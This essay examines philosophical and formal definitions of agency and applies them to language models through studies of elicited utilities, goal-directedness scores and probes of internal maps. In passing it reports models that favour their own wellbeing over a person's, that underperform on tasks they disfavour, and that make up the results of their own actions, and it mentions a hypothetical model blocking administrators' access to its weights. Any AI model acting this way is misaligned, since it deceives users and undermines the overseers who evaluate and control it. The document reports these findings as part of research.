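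Kenton and colleagues give a firm as an ordinary example of an agent, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Suppose each unit costs £2 to make and the firm sells 100 − 10p units at a price of £p. Its profit, (p − 2)(100 − 10p), is highest at £6. If customers become twice as sensitive and buy 100 − 20p units, the best price is £3.50. A firm that learns this and cuts its price to £3.50 passes the test. A firm that always charges three times its costs also starts at £6, but it fails the test because it keeps that price even though it no longer sells anything.

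The test doesn't settle whether the agent is the firm or the people in it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar question about a learning program in which a "critic" estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" takes the action with the best estimate. Their algorithm identifies two agents, an actor that seeks a high estimate and a critic that seeks an accurate one. If the model leaves out the critic's estimates, the algorithm identifies a single agent that seeks reward. They accept both models as accurate, but not a third in which only the critic is an agent, because that model implies that the program isn't trying to influence the reward. A firm's managers and the analysts who advise them could likewise be two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model.

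Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the system's boundary so that its semantic information is as large as possible. This might favour the colony over the single ant, because what one ant knows about a good nest benefits all her nestmates. But the value of information adds up even across unrelated systems. Two bacteria in separate dishes have more of it together than either has alone, so a search for the largest total would treat them as one agent. The value *per bit* avoids this problem, because the pair can't score higher than the better of the two bacteria. By that measure, the colony would score higher than the ant only if a bit of information about nests did more for the colony's survival than for the ant's.

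## Are language models agents on these accounts?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers build very different things around such networks, and people call nearly all of them "the model" or "the agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent. OpenAI's definition requires a system to accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic's requires a language model to direct its own processes and use of tools. Neither settles where the agent begins and ends, and there are at least four candidates:

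- The frozen network, a fixed function from text to probabilities. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system.
- One conversation, in which a program repeatedly picks a token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the transcript and waits for the user's reply.
- The model in a loop with tools, where the program also carries out commands, such as running code, and adds the results to the transcript.
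- The training process, which adjusts the network's weights until its outputs score well, and which includes the engineers who decide what counts as a good score.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the view that users talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which belongs to a single conversation thread rather than to the network or the hardware. If the network were the agent, it would seem to contradict itself when it argued for a tax in one thread and against it in another. Treating each thread as having its own quasi-agent makes this a disagreement between two of them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. Dennett would see little left to determine, since he holds that having beliefs is just being reliably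 predictable when others attribute beliefs and desires to you.

### Beliefs, next words and roles

*True Believers* would count a conversation as an intentional system if beliefs and desires predict it better than other short descriptions do. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that beliefs and desires do help predict conversations. In one of its examples, a model uses the invented name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. If we assume that the model intends the name to refer to him, we can predict what it writes and how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the model has internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

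DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, treats this kind of success as a problem for the criterion, which he thinks ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions for their words to mean anything, although readers can still learn from them. Shanahan takes a position in between, holding that the word "belief" suits creatures that change what they do after finding things out. A model that only converses can't walk over to a pot and check whether it is full of water, but the word needs fewer caveats as a system gains vision, tools and a body.

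A popular rival description, that a model only predicts the next word, by itself tells an observer very little about what the model will write. She has to work out how the text would plausibly continue. If the text so far shows a helpful assistant fixing a bug, she has to ask what such an assistant would do next, which means taking the intentional stance towards the assistant.

The idea that a model is playing a role also relies on beliefs and desires, but it assigns them to a character rather than to the network. If the goals belong to the character, they should change when the user sets up a different one, whereas at least some should persist if the network has goals of its own.

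### Do a model's choices fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for persistent preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it preferred. It had to answer "A" or "B". They asked in both orders and pooled the answers, then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

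P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The largest models had cyclic preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options, whereas coin flips would produce cycles in 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

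The fitted utilities are better evidence of agency than the trivial utility function that rewards a system for whatever it does, because they compress the model's answers. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and two numbers per outcome predict most of the model's choices between them.

Some of those utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing the model to choose had produced this preference. They gave GPT-4o similar comparisons between 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again favoured some countries over others. When they used a five-point scale that included a neutral answer, it chose "No preference" every time.

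GPT-4o's neutral answers show that different utility functions fit its answers to two versions of the same question. They don't show that it lacks a utility function, because indifference is coherent. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which tested 24 models, also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These two options made up 48% to 100% of answers about stated preferences, depending on the model. "Depends" is a bigger problem for a utility function than indifference, because it may mean that the model's preferences are incomplete, like those of the woman choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

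In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to new cases. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, a statement about cleaning up a river might range from slightly less rubbish to drinkable water. They compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers the clean river to some other outcome should still prefer it when the river is even cleaner. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. "Reasoning" means the model works through the question before answering.

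| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

When GPT-5.4 with reasoning compared two versions of the same statement directly, it chose the stronger one 99.4% of the time. The full-sized GPT-5.4 was less consistent than GPT-5.4 Mini, which is evidence against the idea that coherence simply increases with scale.

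The test is strict in that one changed answer out of 20 can be enough to fail, but a model also passes if it gives the same answer however good the river gets. This leniency may have helped Opus 4.6. With reasoning on, only 58% of its comparisons showed a reliable trend across the seven versions, the lowest figure for any model tested. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a related problem: no single utility function could faithfully summarise models' estimates of what a person would pay for things.

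In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these preferences affect anything besides answers to questions about preferences. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the prize.

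Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models weren't doing their best in these entries, because when Zhou and Ackerman kept the prize the same and added a plea for good work, the new entries won 76.8% of the time. This counts against the objection that a maximiser with no reason to save effort would do its best for any prize it preferred to nothing. Entries by a model described as "world-class" beat those by one described as "skilled" 61.2% of the time, as we would expect from the role-play description.

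The models responded somewhat to consequences, since their work got worse when the prize was something harmful. But the utilities that predicted their choices so well did not predict how hard they worked. Expected-utility theory, which is supposed to cover all of an agent's choices, therefore fits these models' survey answers much better than their writing.

### Ability and effort

To measure a model's goal-directedness, we have to choose a target other than its own text. The text is the model's action, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal defined over its own actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that maximum is ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 nats per token, and even a program that prints the same word forever reaches it. A better target is something the text might bring about, as in Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a model that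 tries to block administrators' access to its weights.

Even with a good target, a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the score

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is that of random actions, and R* is what the model could achieve by making full use of its abilities.

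In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five simulated blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. For an 8 cm block, one measurement has a standard error of 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 has a standard error of 0.2 cm. To estimate R*, the height the model could manage, they recorded its errors when measuring a block was its whole task, and simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size. If random towers average 15 cm, R* is 17 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

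The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took only one per block. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower, which lowered its score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" closed only part of the gap between its abilities and its performance.

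These models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues could not properly test reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions. But the gap between ability and effort remains, since the newer models in Zhou and Ackerman's 2026 experiments also did better work after a plea to do so.

When the prize was something harmful, those models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no prize. A low score for an assigned goal can therefore be a sign that a model has another goal, such as avoiding harm. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest that training that rewards short answers might make models less likely to measure a block 16 times.

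*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines the internals of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, as well as its behaviour. The model saw a map of a grid and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. It made an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. In mazes with a single route, it chose the correct move 67% of the time. An observer who knows the goal therefore needs about 1.45 bits per move to record the model's behaviour, compared with 2 bits for guessing.

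The goal did not explain all of the model's behaviour. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Describing the model as a predictor of familiar text helps explain these moves.

The researchers also trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the map from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. It correctly identified up to about 75% of the squares. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is weaker for mazes, where the figure was 37% and an arbitrary map would agree with roughly one move in four. In preliminary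 experiments, altering a single layer of the activity used to reconstruct the map did not change the model's moves, so the model may contain the map without using it to choose them.

### Adapting within a conversation

To apply Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test, suppose someone secretly swaps the commands for left and right in the grid. The frozen network doesn't change. But when the model runs in a loop, the next map shows that it went the wrong way, and it might infer the swap and reverse its commands.

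If the model's policy is the rule that turns a whole transcript into the next token, only the transcript has changed. If its policy is how it moves within one grid, and the conversation includes many grids, then its policy has changed. The second reading fits Kenton and colleagues better, because they treat learning between trials as a change of policy. On that reading, it is the conversation that passes the test, as Chalmers's view would suggest, because the model has to learn the swap again in a new conversation without the old transcript. The rotated grids did not test this, since the model could see the new layout and its commands worked as before.

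The training process passes the test more easily, because training with swapped commands would produce a network that used them correctly. Calling a model a next-word predictor is also partly right as a description of training, since the first stage selects for accurate prediction, but a network need not have the same goal as the process that made it.

Whether a model passes the information-theoretic tests again depends on details. It has "choice" in Hafez and colleagues' sense at a temperature of 0.7, the setting in the grid experiments, but not at 0, where it always picks the most probable token. Kagan and colleagues would probably not count it as an agent at either setting, because fixed weights determine how it combines past and present, even though the transcript gives it a memory.

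### Does a model have anything to maintain?

The table compares the likely results of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test with those of the adaptation test. All are inferences from the definitions.

| Candidate | Changes its policy when its actions have different effects | Needs information to stay in existence |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | No | No |
| One conversation | Possibly, over repeated trials | A little, if users abandon unhelpful conversations |
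| Loop with tools | Possibly, with more feedback to learn from | Only if its resources depend on its results |
| Training process | Yes | Only if its funding depends on its results |

If a network received scrambled information about its users, its answers would get worse, but the file containing its weights would last just as long. A developer might eventually delete a network that gave bad answers, but that is the same situation as the chess program with the strict owner. A model in a loop that had to earn the money for its own computing would be more like the simulated forager, because it would stop running if it misjudged where to find work.

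A model's answers about itself don't settle whether it is an agent on the information-theoretic definition. In Mazeika and colleagues' forced-choice tests, GPT-4o's answers favored its own wellbeing over that of a middle-class American. Even if that is a stable preference, it doesn't make the model's existence depend on the information it has. Conversely, the self-funding model would need information to keep running even if it always answered that it didn't mind being switched off.

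## Is agency a property of the system or of the description chosen?

Every account of agency leaves the observer some decisions about how to describe the system. For example, whether a thermostat's sensor helps it to survive depends on whether the observer treats the system as the box on the wall or the whole room. The observer also has to decide whether a language model's policy covers one grid or a whole conversation, and whether the model adapts depends on that choice.

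| Account | What the observer chooses | A case where the choice matters |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | The rival descriptions, and what the predictor knows and can compute | A child gains from treating a thermostat as an agent, and an engineer doesn't |
| Expected utility | What utility may depend on | Allais choices fit a utility function if regret counts as part of an outcome, but not if only money does |
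| Compression | The programming language and the initial weights | In a language with a built-in planner, P(agent) may never exceed 8/9 |
| Goal-directedness | The target variables and the system's options | A stone scores 0 or 1.1 nats for staying put, depending on the options listed |
| Adaptation | The variables in the causal model | A thermometer is a decision in one model and a goal in another |
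| Information use | The boundary, timescale, starting conditions and viability function | A sensor is worth 1 bit to the room and nothing to the box |

### Four conditions and four choices

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a "reference frame". The paper turns Barandiaran and colleagues' account into four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal. A frame consists of four commitments, each used to decide whether one of these conditions holds.

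They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could enclose its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers.

Moving a boundary like this can change whether a system counts as an agent. If the coin in a coin-flipping heater is part of the system, the heater's policy is random, so by McGregor and colleagues' theorem it can't be uniquely optimal for any goal. If the coin is outside the system, the heater's policy is a deterministic response to the coin and is uniquely optimal for some goal. But one could reply that the heater with its coin and the heater without it are different systems, each with a definite answer. Abel and colleagues expect this reply,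 so their argument doesn't depend on boundaries alone.

To illustrate what it means for a system to be the source of its actions, "Agency Is Frame-Dependent" contrasts a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. For a general way to distinguish such cases, it uses the work of Kenton and colleagues, who accept that their causal test depends on which variables the model contains. This dependence doesn't make the choice of variables arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues require that an experimenter know how to measure and change each variable, and that no value of one variable rule out a value of another by definition. A modeller who adds the blueprint to a model of a thermometer factory also learns why the thermometer changes, which she couldn't learn from the smaller model.

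Abel and colleagues' strongest argument is about goals. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour is also optimal under a reward function that gives zero for everything. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of whether the goal helps with prediction. They infer that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary". The answer does depend on a principle, but some principles are better than others, and one that accepts the rock's supposed goal doesn't help us predict what the rock will do.

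Lotfi Zadeh remarked in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A mouse that follows cheese from side to side changes its movements but not the rule that produces them, so someone has to decide which changes count as adaptation.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame. They also leave open how to choose one, though they suggest Dennett's view could become a rule for choosing frames by predictive or explanatory power.

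### Does "relative" mean "subjective"?

A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30 is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither is her "real" velocity, but it would be wrong to say that she is moving at 20 relative to the ground. Similarly, the thermostat's sensor is worth 1 bit to the room and nothing to the box, and both claims are true whatever the observer thinks.

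We can convert a velocity from one reference frame to another by adding the frames' relative velocity, but to get from a system's score for one goal to its score for another, we have to go back to its behaviour.

Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same facts in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison is flawed because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions. In his example, Jones and Brown interpret Ella differently and make different predictions about her, whereas switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes a prediction about whether a pond will freeze.

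Some of the observer's choices, such as the zero and unit of a utility function, are conventions, like temperature scales. Others change the question. Choosing warmth rather than comfort as a heater's target is like asking for the distance to York rather than Leeds. A choice can also be mistaken, as when a modeller lists "left" and "right" among a stone's options, which is false of the stone.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason they give is that it is hard to decide how finely to specify a goal. A mouse may want any cheese, this particular cheese, or this cheese now, and if the goal is to "obtain" cheese, it is unclear whether legal ownership would be enough. They also point out that Dennett's stance allows several good interpretations of the same behaviour, so a measure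 based on it can't be said to reveal the system's one true goal.

These are good reasons not to treat a high score as proof that a system has exactly the goal in question, but they don't make the fit itself subjective. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time fits the hypothesis that it wants cheese better than a mouse that moves at random, and this difference lies in how the mice behave. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers make their assumptions clear.

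For Dennett, we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but the facts determine how well it works. We can miss a real pattern. If someone rewrote the picture of black bars in "Real Patterns" as a string of characters, each standing for four dots, we would probably see only a jumble, but a shorter description would still exist. People can also see patterns that aren't there, as in astrology. Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns, but never by betting on them.

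However, a fact can be objective without being worth knowing. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. The location of this point doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it is useless to science. The fact that every stone maximises some utility function is objective but useless in much the same way.

### Can the system settle the choices?

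In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a way to make some of these choices less subjective. A scientist would search for the boundary, timescale and starting conditions that maximise some measure of semantic information. For the starting conditions, one version is

p* = argmax ΔV(q),

where q ranges over the possible joint distributions of system and environment, and ΔV(q) is how much viability the system would lose if someone scrambled its information.

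The birds that remember where they hid their food show how this might work for timescales. Scrambling their memories would kill hardly any of them within a minute, and within a century they would all be dead anyway. Scrambling reduces survival most over some period in between, perhaps a winter, and that period depends on how long a bird can go without food, not on the scientist's choice. But for the salmon, the same method might select a period that leaves out its return to the river.

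The method is less promising for finding boundaries, because the largest total semantic information could belong to a huge collection of unrelated bacteria. Someone also has to choose the viability function and which measure of semantic information to maximise.

Descriptions can also be judged by how well they keep predicting a system's behavior when conditions change. Suppose a broken thermostat leaves its heater at a constant power, which happens to keep the room at 20 °C for a week. The description "it wants the room to be at 20 °C" fits the broken thermostat that week as well as it would fit a working one. If an observer then opens a window, the working thermostat turns up the heat and the broken one lets the room cool. Although the observer chose this test, its result depends on the thermostat.

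An observer has to decide which changes to a system to test, since even a working thermostat fails if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But if one description predicts what happens after each of two changes, and another predicts what happens after only one of them, the first description is better for anyone who wants to predict the system. Two descriptions might each succeed where the other fails, in which case Dennett's indeterminacy remains.

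*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers an observer who knows the optimal policy for every mixture of certain local changes to an environment. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, she can in almost all cases work out from this behaviour the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects the utility. The proof works by finding the mixture at which the best decision switches.

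For example, suppose a mouse wants cheese and has learned that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. An observer who doesn't know this number leaves the cheese where it is in a proportion q of trials, moves it to the left in the rest, and gives the mouse time to learn the new odds. The cheese is now on the right with probability 0.9q, so the best choice switches from right to left when q falls below 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. When she sees the mouse switch at that point, she can calculate that the original probability was about 0.5/0.56, or 0.9.

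The experiment could also expose a wrong guess about the goal. At q = 0 the observer knows the cheese is always on the left, so a mouse that has learned this and still goes right is probably avoiding the cheese. The theorem assumes optimal policies, though, and real mice don't respond perfectly to every change. It also concerns what an observer can infer from a policy, not how a system stores the policy, so a large enough lookup table could pass.

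### Should the mechanism decide?

Some people would decide whether a system is an agent by looking inside it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are things in the head, as real as cells or viruses. On a similar view of goals, a system has a goal only if some internal state represents that goal and causes the behaviour. This view would exclude Block's machine full of stored conversations, and it seems to make agency depend less on how an observer chooses to describe the system.

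Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera look for signs of goals inside language models in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Their definition starts from behaviour. It compares how likely a policy is to result from optimising a randomly chosen reward function with how likely it is to result from choosing a policy at random:

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

These probabilities are hard to calculate, so they train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each source. If the classifier gives a 0.9 probability that a policy came from optimising a reward, then G = 0.9/0.1 = 9. In another version, the reward depends on only a few states or transitions, so the goal is simpler and pursuing it tends to require looking further ahead.

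Xu and Rivera applied this version to language models by analogy. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, scoring some copies on every token and others on one random token per sequence. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their internal activity. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies scored on ten tokens between the other two groups.

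The classifier detects something that carries over between datasets, but it is doubtful that this is goal-directedness. Scoring a model on one random token gives it less feedback without making its goal more distant. Xu and Rivera call their definition "agnostic about the agent's internal structure". They use the internal activity as evidence and don't claim that the mechanism defines the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that different mechanisms can serve the same goal, so a probe trained on some of those mechanisms may miss the others. They add that a goal can depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese but be aware only of searching for something yellow.

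Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and tried to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Their probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. A network's weights determine its response to every input, so if the two groups respond differently, the weights must contain the difference. Giving each network a few test inputs might have revealed which task it had learned.

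What an observer finds inside a system also depends on the method she uses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used a non-linear network to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's map. A linear probe correctly identified only 39% of the squares in 11 × 11 grids, about half as many as the non-linear network. When probes were used to read the model's planned moves before it had reasoned about them, the best one got the first move right 42% of the time and the first five all right 7% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing. Whether this counts as having a plan depends on how many moves the observer requires the probe to get right, and how often.

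A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Altering a single layer didn't change the model's moves, but altering all the layers at once, at certain points in the text, did. Experiments like this are another way to test a description under changed conditions, with the changes made inside the system.

Dennett replied to Fodor that a pattern in behaviour doesn't need a matching pattern inside the system. He produced pictures of black bars in two ways. One program drew perfect bars and then added noise. The other started with dots scattered around five centres, then repeatedly picked a small window at random and gave all its dots the majority colour, until fairly sharp edges appeared. No step in the second process drew a bar, but "five black bars" is a good short description of both results.

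Brains may sometimes work like the second program. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice keep track of their progress through a task and needn't represent the goal explicitly to reach it. If we required a stored goal, we might have to say that these mice weren't pursuing one.

Mechanism is more useful for predicting what a system will do in untested situations. After any number of sensible conversations with Block's machine, we would expect the next one to make sense too. Someone who had looked inside would know that the machine has no reply once a conversation runs longer than those it has stored.
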